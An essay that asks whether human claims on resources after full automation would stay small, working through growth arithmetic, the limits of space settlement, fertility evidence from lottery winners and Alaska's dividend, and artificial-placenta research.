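# Would Human Demands on Resources Stay Small? Births, Longer Lives, Enhancement and Copying After Full Automation

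## The premise that humans need only a small share

Full automation is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines can do all the work that people now do for pay. Many writers who have considered what people would live on in such an economy expect it to produce so much that a very small part of its output could keep all of humanity in great comfort. This assumes that there will be about as many people as now and that each will want roughly what a well-off person wants now. Cheaper ways of raising children, an end to ageing and the copying of human minds in software could each make that assumption false.

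The *endowment* is the part of resources or output that a society reserves for humans, whether they hold it as capital, land, energy or a guaranteed income. A *claimant* is anyone entitled to a portion of the endowment, including people who are enhanced, emulated in software or copied. *Per-person demand* is what one claimant uses, or is entitled to, in a year.

### What people would live on

People might still earn wages after full automation, but wages would make up almost none of the economy's income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why using a model in which computers can perform any task, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, total output becomes the sum of computing power and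 human work, with an hour of human work worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. Computing power keeps growing and the human contribution does not, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total.

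Whether the wage itself would fall is less clear. Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before automation, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, drops that proviso and adds land, which nobody can manufacture, to a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

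Here Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital and W land. Doubling labour and capital on the same land less than doubles output, so each further worker adds less than the one before. If AI workers multiply while technical progress slows, wages fall towards the cost of running an AI system, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance of this within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He also points out that people on such wages could still live well from dividends, government welfare or charity.

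This disagreement hardly matters for the size of the endowment. On both accounts, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and everyone else depends on transfers from them. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts capital's historical share of income in rich countries at 20 to 40 percent and expects it to approach 100 percent under full automation. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth, so a society that wanted all its members to live on income from capital would have to redistribute. Trammell favours a steep, progressive tax on capital. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that a government could index a basic income to total output or total capital. Such an income would be a fixed share of the economy,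 and the hopeful argument is usually made in terms of shares.

### Three ways of dividing everything

The clearest version of that argument comes from two philosophers, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They are interested in *super-beneficiaries*, their term for beings that get far more well-being from a given resource than a present human does. Some digital minds might be like this, and a strict utilitarian would then hand them everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

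- (A) all resources go to humans;
- (B) all resources go to super-beneficiaries;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, (C) is about 99.99 percent as good as (B). For an ordinary human, they suggest, (C) may be "90+% as desirable" as (A), because the economy would be many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Both sides therefore have good reason to agree to (C) in advance rather than risk getting nothing.

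Shulman and Bostrom do not derive the 90 percent figure, and whether it can be reached depends on how well-being rises with resources. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules) and the Sun's output at about 12 × 10^15 exajoules a year, some 2 × 10^13 times as much. Suppose humanity's resources grew by that factor and each tenfold increase added the same amount to a person's well-being. The Sun's whole output would then provide about 13.3 such increases. Giving up 99.99 percent of it would remove four of them, leaving people with 70 percent of the possible gain. For people to keep 90 percent, the total would have to be forty tenfold increases, far more than one star can provide. If well-being instead levels off, so that past some point more resources do almost nothing for a person,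 90 percent is easy to reach, because 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is still nearly two billion times what humanity uses now.

The comparison is most convincing if human wants have a limit. It also assumes that the number of humans stays roughly constant. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that this assumption can fail, and warn in the same paper that rapidly reproducing digital minds could exhaust a basic income. If some of those minds are emulations of human beings, with a human's claim to the endowment, they would draw on the 0.01 percent meant for humans.

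### Claimants multiplied by per-person demand

Total human demand D is the number of claimants N multiplied by average per-person demand d:

D = N × d

For small annual changes, the growth rate of a product is close to the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If Y is again total output, the share of output that humans need is D/Y, and it grows at roughly

(growth of N) + (growth of d) − (growth of Y).

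The human share of output rises whenever the growth rates of the number of claimants and of demand per person add up to more than the growth rate of output. Suppose the number of claimants grows by 1 percent a year, demand per person by 2 percent and output by 2.5 percent. The human share then grows by about 0.5 percent a year. Starting from 0.01 percent of output, it reaches 1 percent after about 920 years and all of output after about 1,840. If the law instead keeps the endowment at 0.01 percent, the average person's portion still grows by 1.5 percent a year, but their demands grow by 2 percent.

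Several processes could raise N. Automated childcare and ectogenesis (gestation outside the body) would reduce the money and effort needed to have and raise children. Communities that favour large families could make up more of each generation if their children keep that preference. Ending ageing would prevent most deaths, so even modest birth rates would increase the population. Anyone with an emulation, a software model of a person's brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would, could copy it as fast as hardware allowed. Demand per person could rise as well. Enhanced people might have uses for resources that nobody has now. An emulation on faster hardware would live through more years per calendar year and use resources for each of them. Positional goods could also add to demand, because people value them for ranking above what others have and growth cannot supply them to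 everyone. However, birth rates have so far fallen as societies grew richer.

Output could grow faster than human demands for a long time, but not forever. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of only 1 percent a year, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Output growth must eventually slow to almost nothing, and after that, even slight lasting growth in human demands raises the human share.

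The end point is the *Malthusian limit*, where population has grown until each member has only enough to survive and reproduce. Thomas Malthus described the mechanism in the 1790s, and Jones restates his arithmetic in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*. Food production grows by the same amount each generation (1, 2, 3, 4) while population doubles (1, 2, 4, 8), so by the fourth generation there is half as much food per head. Malthus was wrong about the following two centuries because technology made production grow exponentially too, and faster than population. In a passage that Jones quotes, the economist Robert Solow later complained that *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had built its conclusion into its assumptions by letting demand grow exponentially while technology improved only in discrete steps. The same complaint applies to an argument that multiplies output by many powers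 of ten while holding human demand fixed.

### How long a ten-thousandfold reserve lasts

If humans start by using 0.01 percent of output, output has stopped growing, and they may eventually use all of it, their demand can grow ten-thousandfold before it reaches the limit. That is about 13.3 doublings, which would take about 266 years if demand doubled every 20 years. If demand grew by 1 percent a year, it would take about 925 years (log 10,000 / log 1.01).

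World energy use is small compared with the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, puts energy use at about 1.5 × 10^13 watts and sunlight at 1.74 × 10^17 watts, a ratio of about one part in 10,000. Newer figures from Nachtrieb and Smith give one part in 8,650. They also report that world energy use grew by 2.14 percent a year between 1964 and 2024. At that rate, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in a little over 420 years.

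The next table applies the same calculation to larger reserves. The figures for the Sun come from Nachtrieb and Smith, and the starting demand is today's energy use.

| Reserve, as a multiple of starting demand | Demand doubles every 20 years | Demand grows 1% a year | Demand grows 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 266 years | 925 years | 9,200 years |
| 0.01% of the Sun's output (1.9 × 10^9) | 616 years | 2,150 years | 21,400 years |
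| All of the Sun's output (1.9 × 10^13) | 882 years | 3,070 years | 30,600 years |

The table shows that the size of the reserve affects how long it lasts much less than the growth rate does. A reserve ten times larger allows 3.3 more doublings of demand, which take 66 years if demand doubles every 20. Technology that lets people live equally well on a tenth of the energy has the same effect as multiplying the reserve by ten a single time. If negotiators were deciding whether humans should get 0.01 or 0.1 percent of resources, the difference would also be those 66 years.

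Heat may set an earlier limit for people who stay on Earth, because all the energy they use ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate away. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate with simple models that energy use growing by about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. Nachtrieb and Smith likewise find that 1 percent growth would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in about 1,000 years. They also give a figure of 67 years, but they get it by extending the recent 15 percent annual growth in AI's electricity use. Only the slower rates are relevant here, because AI's growth has little to do with what human claimants want.

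### Why settling space does not remove the problem

The obvious reply is that people need not stay on Earth, or near the Sun. Jones considers the first step, leaving Earth but staying near the Sun. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times the energy that falls on the Earth, so a civilization that had filled the Earth could expand enormously by surrounding the Sun with collectors and habitats. If it grew at 1.1 percent a year, it would fill that space in 1,967 years. At 2.8 percent, the growth rate of the old American frontier, it would take 779 years. It would then need other stars to keep growing.

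Other stars are plentiful, but nobody can reach them faster than light, which limits how quickly the supply of resources can grow. If the frontier of settlement moves outward in all directions at a constant speed v, then after t years it encloses a sphere of radius vt and volume (4/3)πv³t³. The volume's growth rate, which is its yearly increase divided by its size, is 3/t. This rate doesn't depend on v, so faster ships make the sphere larger at every date without changing its growth rate. The volume grows by 10 percent a year after 30 years, 3 percent after 100 years and 1 percent after 300 years. From then on, demand that grows steadily at 1 percent a year grows faster than the supply.

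Resources last well past year 300, because supply by then far exceeds demand. Suppose demand starts at the full output of one Sun and grows by 1 percent a year, the frontier moves at the speed of light, every star counts as a Sun, and there are 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, as there are near the Sun. Demand then catches up with supply after about 1,850 years. The true date would be earlier, because the Galaxy's disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick, and a sphere wider than that gains new stars more slowly.

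*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) summarizes a 2002 paper by McInnes about a civilization that starts from a sphere the size of the Earth and expands only as fast as it must to keep its population density constant. If the population grows 1 percent a year, the frontier has to reach the speed of light after 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light-years, and crowding is unavoidable from then on. McInnes called this boundary the light cage. Wiley repeats the calculation with a more plausible top speed of a twentieth of the speed of light. The civilization then reaches the cage after 7,000 years, at a radius of only 15 light-years, with 52 stars inside.

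This literature is mostly about why astronomers have found no alien civilizations, and its critics have objected mainly to the collapse that McInnes expects at the boundary. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that a civilization which reached such a limit might grow more slowly instead. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) similarly suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, while slower growth would still allow it to settle space. Wiley adds that human population growth already seems to be levelling off. These are good objections to a prediction of collapse, but they don't change the arithmetic, because growth slows in all of them. For the human endowment, the open question is whether people's own preferences, a law or poverty would slow it.

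Wiley also doubts that people could move between stars in large enough numbers for one system's crowding to affect its neighbours. He finds this reassuring because a failing world could not cause others to fail. But the inhabitants of a crowded system would have to build starships at an exponentially increasing rate to relieve the crowding by emigration.

### Whether demand could grow, whether it would, and how soon

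Much of the argument about this premise confuses three questions. One is whether demand *could* outgrow a fixed endowment. The calculations above show that it could, because once output has stopped growing, any steady growth rate in demand above zero is enough, given time. That is a weak conclusion, since it holds for 0.001 percent a year as well as for 10 percent, and nobody needs to plan today for a shortage a million years away.

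Whether demand *would* grow depends on what people choose and on the rules they live under. World population growth fell from a peak of 2.2 percent a year in the early 1960s to 1.1 percent when Jones was writing, and a food shortage doesn't explain the fall. If growth kept slowing until population stopped rising, a fixed endowment might last indefinitely. But some rules could make demand grow. Trammell argues that with no limit on inequality, the future belongs to those who start rich and save the most, however few children they have. If governments cap inequality, he thinks, it could belong to those with the highest birth rates, and an equal stipend for every new person would weaken one of the present restraints on having children, because parents would no longer pay for an extra child mainly out of their own family's share.

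The processes differ most in speed. Even at frontier birth rates, a population takes a generation to double. Shulman and Bostrom expect populations of software minds to change as much in a fraction of a lifetime as human populations would in centuries. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net in a world with such minds would need regulations on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". A society with a ten-thousandfold reserve would have nine centuries to work out those rules if the number of claimants grew 1 percent a year, but thirteen years if the number doubled every year.

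## How wealth changes the number of children people have

The best reason to expect few human claimants is that people have had fewer children as their societies have grown richer. Demographers call this the *demographic transition*. Death rates and birth rates both start high, then death rates fall, population grows quickly for some generations, and eventually birth rates fall too. The usual measure of births is the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have over her life if today's birth rates at each age stayed the same. According to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, the world's rate dropped from over 5 in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023. That is close to *replacement fertility*, the rate at which each generation replaces itself, which is about 2.1 in countries where few children die.

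Small differences in fertility around the replacement level have large effects over centuries. With 30 years between generations, a total fertility rate of 2.8 makes a population grow by about 1 percent a year. That growth would use up a ten-thousandfold reserve in 925 years. Even a rate of 2.16 gives growth of about 0.1 percent a year. At 1.75 the population shrinks by about 0.6 percent a year, so each person's share of a fixed endowment rises slightly every year.

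Whether wealth itself lowered births is less clear. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) shows that countries began their fertility declines at very different income levels, especially in the late twentieth century, and that the later declines were much faster. At a given income, a country was more likely to start once its geographical and cultural neighbours had, which looks more like the spread of an idea than a response to money. The economist Tom Vogl lists falling mortality, cultural diffusion, socioeconomic change and access to family planning as the causes researchers have debated. The richest countries also no longer have the lowest fertility. Thailand's fertility rate is 0.8, according to Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, while Sweden's was 1.8 in 2018. If something other than income brought births down, further income growth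 will not necessarily keep them down.

### Current fertility and the projections

Nobody knows the world's exact fertility rate, because many countries do not register every birth. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) gives three current estimates: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau.

In August 2026 the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argued in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility for the first time in its history. They argue partly that the usual threshold of 2.1 births per woman is too low for the whole world. More children die in poor countries, so they put global replacement nearer 2.20. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports their projection that world population will peak at about 9 billion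 around 2056. The UN's central projection is much higher. It has population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and still at 10.2 billion in 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. That projection dates from 2024, and the UN still presented it as its latest in September 2026. The US Census Bureau expects 10.9 billion people in 2100.

Recent birth data support the lower figures. Aris reports that 37 countries with new data together had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also separated a worldwide trend from national ones in data for 236 countries since 1950. The worldwide trend peaked in 1978. Of the national trends, 219 are now falling and none is levelling off. Fertility has fallen most outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling.

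Fertility has sometimes recovered from very low levels, but most recoveries have not lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) tracks 55 countries and territories whose fertility rate had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. The rate later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those have since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise occurred because women stopped postponing births, which raises the yearly rate even if nobody ends up with more children.

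IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes the longest projections, which are by the demographer Samir KC. In his central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 and population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. His other scenarios end between about 1 billion and more than 15 billion, depending largely on the fertility level at which countries converge. Even 15 billion is less than twice today's population, so reaching it would use less than one of the 13.3 doublings in a ten-thousandfold reserve. If KC's range held under full automation, births would not threaten the endowment for centuries. But he extends scenarios written for climate research, in which people still work for a living. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that AI could change their own forecast.

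### The price of a child

A model of why wages matter can help show what might happen without them. In 1960 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating children as something that parents want and pay for. Economists call a good *normal* if people buy more of it when they become richer, and Becker thought that children were a normal good. According to the summary in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025), he argued that richer parents would spend more on children, but mostly by spending more on each one.

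Let w be what parents could earn if they worked all the time, and m their income from other sources, such as capital. Each of their n children takes up a fraction κ of their working time and g in money. They spend c on everything else. Their budget is then

c + (κw + g) × n = w + m

The term in brackets is the full price of a child: the wages that parents give up plus the money they spend. With a standard assumption about preferences (logarithmic utility), parents devote a fixed share s of w + m to children, and the number they have is

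n = s × (w + m) / (κw + g)

Extra income from capital raises m and so raises n, which is called the *income effect*. A higher wage raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction, because parents lose more pay for each hour they spend with a child. If all income comes from wages and raising children takes time but no money, the wage cancels out and n = s/κ. For example, parents who devote a fifth of their potential income to children, each of whom takes a tenth of their time, have two children whatever their wage. If g grows faster than income, because parents feel obliged to pay for better schools and bigger homes, they have fewer children as they get richer.

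Now let the wage go to zero while income from capital stays. The formula becomes

n = s × m / g

After full automation, parents no longer lose pay by having children, so the number they can afford depends on how spending per child (g) changes as their capital income (m) grows. Parents with a capital income of 100 who spend a fifth of it on children can have two at 10 each. If their income rises to 1,000 and they still spend a fifth of it on children, they can have two at 100 each or twenty at 10 each.

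Almost nobody would have twenty children, so the formula is probably missing something. It values a parent's time at the wage, which makes time free once the wage is zero, but the hours in a day are still limited and people have other things to do with them. If money no longer limits parents and they want to spend some share, a, of their time on children, they will have a/κ children. With a at a fifth and κ at a tenth, that is again two. If machines take over half the work of raising a child, κ halves and the number rises to four. For people who are already rich, reducing the time that gestation and care take could therefore affect births more than further income would.

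The rules of the endowment also affect how many children people have. If every newborn receives a stipend b, the money cost of a child falls from g to g − b. Once b covers g, an extra child costs the parents no money, and only their time and wishes limit the number. Trammell's worry about equal stipends for new people is about the g − b term.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models an economy in which people work when young and live on savings when old, and firms use AI as a separate kind of capital. Raising children takes parents' time, valued at the wage, but no separate spending. Better AI raises births modestly through the income effect, while longer lives reduce them because people save more for retirement. The result depends on the assumption that AI replaces workers in some tasks but makes labour more valuable overall, so wages rise. If AI can replace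 labour more easily than standard estimates suggest, wages and births both fall. Young households in the model live on wages and company dividends, so a fall in wages reduces their income as well as the pay they give up to raise children. An endowment would protect people from that loss of income. The model's main result therefore applies to an economy in which people still have jobs, and it gives little guidance about one in which they live on capital.

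### What lottery winners do

Rich people usually also have higher wages, more education and different backgrounds than poor people, so comparing the two groups cannot show how money alone affects births. A lottery prize gives people more money without changing their wage, so studying winners comes close to isolating the income effect.

Bulman and colleagues used federal tax records to follow more than 888,000 Americans who had won at least $1,000 in a state lottery between the ages of 25 and 44. They compared births before and after the win, between winners of large and small prizes, and between winners and people who would win six years later. Each $100,000 won raised the chance of having a baby in the following year by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.9 points for people without children. After five years the difference had disappeared. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than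 0.01 children per $100,000. Only prizes of over $1 million, which averaged about ten times the cost of raising a child, were associated with larger families, and that result was marginally significant.

Most new parents in the comparison group were working or studying, but the prizes mainly increased births among people who then did neither. The money seems to have let them stay at home with a young child, which suggests that they had been putting off having children because they would lose pay.

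*Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat larger effect in Sweden. The researchers sorted about 88,000 lottery observations into groups within which only chance decided the size of the prize. They followed the players, who were 18 to 44 when they won, for up to ten years. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000, or more than five years of median disposable income) led to 0.033 more children after ten years, at the edge of statistical significance. Men had 0.056 more, a rise of about 14 percent. The estimate for women was smaller and indistinguishable from zero, but the researchers could not rule out that the true effects were the same for men and women. In Taiwan, Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) found 0.06 more children for a prize of 5 million Taiwan dollars, mostly first children. Winners who were already parents tended instead to buy homes near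 better schools or pay for education abroad, much as Becker expected.

Cesarini and colleagues put the three countries on a common scale:

| Country | Extra children per 100 winners within five years, for each $100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Taiwan | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Sweden | 2.11 | 0.90 |
| All three combined | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The combined effect is positive but tiny. Giving $100,000 to each of a hundred people produces about one extra child. Real winners respond far less than the simple formula predicts, in which children take only their parents' time and a windfall that doubles a family's total resources doubles its number of children. The response was larger in a much poorer society. Cesarini and colleagues cite an 1832 land lottery in the American state of Georgia, in which the average winner received land worth about five years of an unskilled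 labourer's pay and went on to have 0.18 more children than non-winners, a difference that lasted through 18 years.

A finding of "almost no effect" from a $100,000 prize does not guarantee almost no effect from a ten-thousandfold increase in output, because small effects could add up if wealth grows enough. Tsai and colleagues estimate a wealth elasticity of 0.15, meaning that 10 percent more wealth goes with about 1.5 percent more children. If that held at any scale, people who became ten times richer would have 1.4 times as many children (10^0.15), and people who became a hundred times richer would have twice as many. A country with a total fertility rate of 1.5 would reach 2.1 with the tenfold increase and 3.0 with the hundredfold increase. At 3.0, its population would grow by about 1.2 percent a year. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and the American results suggest a flatter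 response.

A general rise in wealth may also increase births less than a prize does. Between a fifth and two fifths of the increase in children among Swedish men who won came about because they married more and divorced less. If they married because they had become richer than other men, making everybody richer would not have the same effect, since their rank would stay the same. Cesarini and colleagues say that their estimate would then be an upper bound on the effect of a general rise in living standards.

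Lotteries also leave the rest of society unchanged. The winners mostly grew up expecting to work, many had already decided about children, and their friends and partners still had jobs. The studies therefore cannot show how many children people would want if they and everyone they knew had been wealthy since birth.

### Housing wealth and Alaska's dividend

Rising house prices also give homeowners wealth they did not earn by working. Researchers usually compare owners with renters, who don't gain from the rise. Bulman and colleagues note that these researchers generally find more births when a family's finances improve, but in most cases could not follow people long enough to see whether they had more children in total. Higher house prices also raise the cost of the space needed for another child. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick regard the overall effect of house prices on births as ambiguous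 because higher prices make owners richer and renters poorer.

Alaska's yearly dividend is closer to an endowment. Since 1982 the state has paid it to every resident, including children, from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which it built up from oil revenue. In the model, the dividend raises m for the parents and adds a stipend b for each child, so it should encourage births more than a prize of equal value. *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* (Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, 2020) found that the dividend increased fertility and that women had their children closer together.

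Changes in when women have children complicate the finding. If women start at 25 instead of 28, births rise for several years even if each woman ends up with the same number of children. Luo and Zhou (2026) tried to separate earlier births from additional ones using survey data from 1976 to 2025. They found that the dividend mostly made births earlier. The first generations of women to receive it had about 0.1 more children each over their lives, and the effect was weaker for later generations.

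An extra 0.1 births per woman would not return most rich countries to replacement. It would matter for a population already near 2.1, since a lasting rise to 2.2 means growth of about 0.16 percent a year. The evidence is thin, though. When Singh et al. reviewed American cash transfers, they knew of only two evaluations of how such programmes affect births, both about Alaska. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* reports that Alaska's dividend had no effect on employment, although it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Alaskans therefore still have jobs and lose pay when they take time off for a child, a cost that full automation would remove.

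### Why births are low, and what abundance would change

Forecasts for an economy without wages depend on why births are low now, and the main explanations lead to different predictions.

The lottery results are the strongest evidence against the idea that people have few children because they can't afford more, and that abundance would therefore produce many more births. Winners who could easily pay for another child rarely have one. Singapore is further evidence against it. It is one of the richest countries in Asia, yet Aris reports that its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. The government has set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, but it is too early to judge their effect.

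The income parents give up to care for children is harder to dismiss as a reason for having fewer. In *Downside of Fertility*, the economist Claudia Goldin connects the decline in American births with later and fewer marriages, women's desire for careers, and "greedy" jobs, which pay disproportionately more to people who will work evenings and weekends. Couples lose income by sharing childcare equally when one of them could earn much more by always being available. Full automation would end such jobs, so on this account births should rise, perhaps by a lot. Studies of lottery winners have not tested this, because winning does not remove the need for careers across society or end the winner's own.

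Goldin also gives a reason to expect the opposite, at least for a while. Comparing countries, she argues that those with the lowest fertility today grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s after long stagnation or decline. In her account, their economies changed faster than people's beliefs about family life, and the resulting conflicts between generations and between men and women contributed to a steep fall in births. AI could drive even faster economic growth. It is uncertain whether this would cause the same conflicts, because many of them were about how to combine women's paid work with work at home, and machines could do both.

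Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think no common explanation fits a decline that has reached rich and poor countries alike. They favour changed preferences and social norms "more by elimination than by conviction". They also conjecture that modern societies' reliance on large organizations and formal credentials makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier, and that women's position outside the home has changed more than men's role inside it. An end to paid work would remove part of this pressure, because parents would have less reason to spend heavily on credentials that no employer wanted, unless schools and degrees survived as marks of status. But if people simply prefer to have one child or none, abundance will let them do so. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that birth control may explain more of the pattern than Fernández-Villaverde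 and Norrick allow, with long delays before it was available in practice. Contraception will remain available after full automation, so births would still depend on what people want.

Births may also be low because too few people form couples, and the lottery studies give more reason to think that money would help with this. Tsai and colleagues attribute about 29 percent of the effect of lottery wins on births in Taiwan to more marriages. In the United States, a win raised the chance of marriage by about the same amount for single men and single women, and the effect stopped growing once prizes passed $250,000. Bulman and colleagues think this is consistent with people believing they need a certain amount of money before they marry. If that is the obstacle, a decent endowment would remove it for everyone, and further wealth would add little. If people instead choose partners who are richer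 than their rivals, a universal endowment would change nothing, because it would not change who is richer.

Children also compete with everything else people enjoy. In the model, better ways to spend free time lower a, the share of their time that parents want to give to children, and more money cannot offset this. This is the only explanation under which abundance would clearly reduce births, because people would have more free time and more things to fill it with. The evidence for it so far is weak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider whether smartphones have lowered births by replacing time spent together in person, and conclude that phones have sped up the decline more than they have caused it.

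On balance, the studies make it unlikely that money alone would change fertility much, but they don't show what would happen if people also got back the time they now spend at work. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick observe that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1 children per woman. Nor would anything keep it from rising above that level. They add that because children come in whole numbers, a small change can move a generation from 1.8 to 1.3, since half of the women need only have one child fewer. If half had one more instead, the rate would be 2.3, and the population would grow by about 0.3 percent a year.

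## Artificial wombs and automated childcare

Someone with a large income and no job would still have to conceive a child, carry it for nine months and look after it for years. Machines might eventually do most of this. The effect on the number of people claiming resources depends on which of these burdens now stop people from having children, and on how many children people would want without them.

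### What a child costs today

The finance company LendingTree puts the cost of raising an American child to age 18 at $303,418, according to CBS News' *Raising a child now costs over $300,000*. College could add $152,000. FOX 2 Detroit's *The 'bare bones' cost of raising a child has spiked* explains that LendingTree assumes two earners with a joint income of about $100,000. It counts housing, food, infant day care, clothing, transport and health insurance, and subtracts tax benefits. The cost is $29,325 a year for the first five years and averages about $12,060 a year after that. The difference is day care, which costs $17,264 a year, or about $86,000 over five years, 28 percent of the total.

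In the American Time Use Survey, adults who live with a child under six spend a little over two hours a day on childcare as their main activity, and adults whose youngest child is older spend about 50 minutes. For two parents over 18 years, that adds up to roughly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The figure for one child is lower because many of these households have several children, but the total excludes time a parent spends cooking or working with a child in the next room.

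Parents, especially mothers, also lose pay and promotions. The economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that having children lowers Danish women's long-run earnings by about 20 percent relative to men's. Full automation would end this loss without any new reproductive technology.

| Part of the cost | Rough size today | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | Small for most couples, but some cannot conceive and it gets harder with age | Eggs and sperm made from other cells |
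| Pregnancy and birth | About 38 weeks from fertilization, with risks to health | Gestation outside the body from the start |
| Hours of care | About 17,000 for two parents | Automated childcare |
| Money | About $303,000 to age 18 | Cheaper goods, and automated care in place of day care |
| Career | About a fifth of a mother's earnings in Denmark | The end of paid work |
| Leisure | Most of the hours of care, once parents have no job | Automated childcare, if parents want to hand the work over |

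### How an artificial placenta works

Abdulraheem (2026), in *Artificial Placenta and Partial Ectogenesis for Extremely Preterm Infants*, distinguishes partial ectogenesis, in which a fetus spends some of the pregnancy outside the uterus, from complete ectogenesis, which would begin at conception. The artificial placentas now in development are for partial ectogenesis and are meant to save babies born far too early. De Bie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates*, report that 36 percent of American babies born at 22 weeks survive, and only 6 percent survive without disability. At that age the lungs are not ready for air, and the ventilators that keep these babies alive also injure their lungs.

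An artificial placenta supplies oxygen to a fetus's blood so that the fetus doesn't have to breathe yet. Doctors deliver the fetus and, before it starts to breathe, put tubes into the blood vessels of the umbilical cord. Blood flows out through the umbilical arteries to an oxygenator, which adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, and returns through the umbilical vein. The fetus floats in warm, sterile fluid, its lungs stay full of liquid, and it receives nutrients through its blood. Once its organs have matured, doctors move it to an ordinary incubator and it begins to breathe, which Abdulraheem calls a planned "second birth".

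In most current designs the fetus's own heart pumps the blood, so the tubes and the oxygenator must offer very little resistance. A team in Toronto added a pump for fetal piglets. Blood flow improved and the piglets lived longer, but 4 of the 13 died of heart failure. De Bie and colleagues think the pump's suction probably contributed.

Researchers have worked on artificial wombs since at least the 1950s. In 1958 Westin and colleagues used an oxygenator to keep seven human fetuses, all too young to survive outside the womb, alive for up to 12 hours. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept lambs alive for up to 28 days.

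In July 2026, the fetaLife project in Barcelona announced that its sheep fetuses had regularly survived for 14 days in an artificial placenta, and for 21 at most, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). Miyara (2026), in *Una incubadora líquida desarrollada en España logró una supervivencia de 21 días*, reports that the team chose to stop at 21 days because each further day cost thousands of euros. Project leader Eduard Gratacós says that every day in the device reduces the risk of death and lasting damage by 2 percent. The team also reported 13 months of survival after birth with good brain development. The only long-term survivor it named is a sheep called Gaia, who spent ten days in the device and has developed as normally as her naturally born sisters. Her health is encouraging, but one sheep isn't enough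 to estimate how often babies would do as well.

The project's leaders told Onda Cero (2026) in September that they hoped for a first test in humans in two or three years. El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno* (2026) reported that by November their spin-off company was finishing preparations for a trial with babies at 22 to 26 weeks of gestation. But Matt Kemp, who leads a similar sheep project in Perth, thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away and hopes to give babies perhaps three or four more weeks of growth, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026).

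These timetables conflict less than they seem to, since a first trial can come many years before routine treatment. Kemp's group has also worked with smaller lambs, which averaged 656 grams, about the size of a human fetus at 22 to 25 weeks, compared with about 1,700 grams in an earlier Barcelona study. After up to two weeks in the device, Kemp's lambs had smaller lungs, livers and kidneys than lambs of the same age in the womb, and one of seven had brain damage. Abdulraheem considers this stunted growth one of the hardest problems, because a placenta makes hormones and regulates growth, which no device yet does. Even good results in lambs might not carry over to humans, since a lamb's brain is less prone to bleeding than a human baby's at the same stage.

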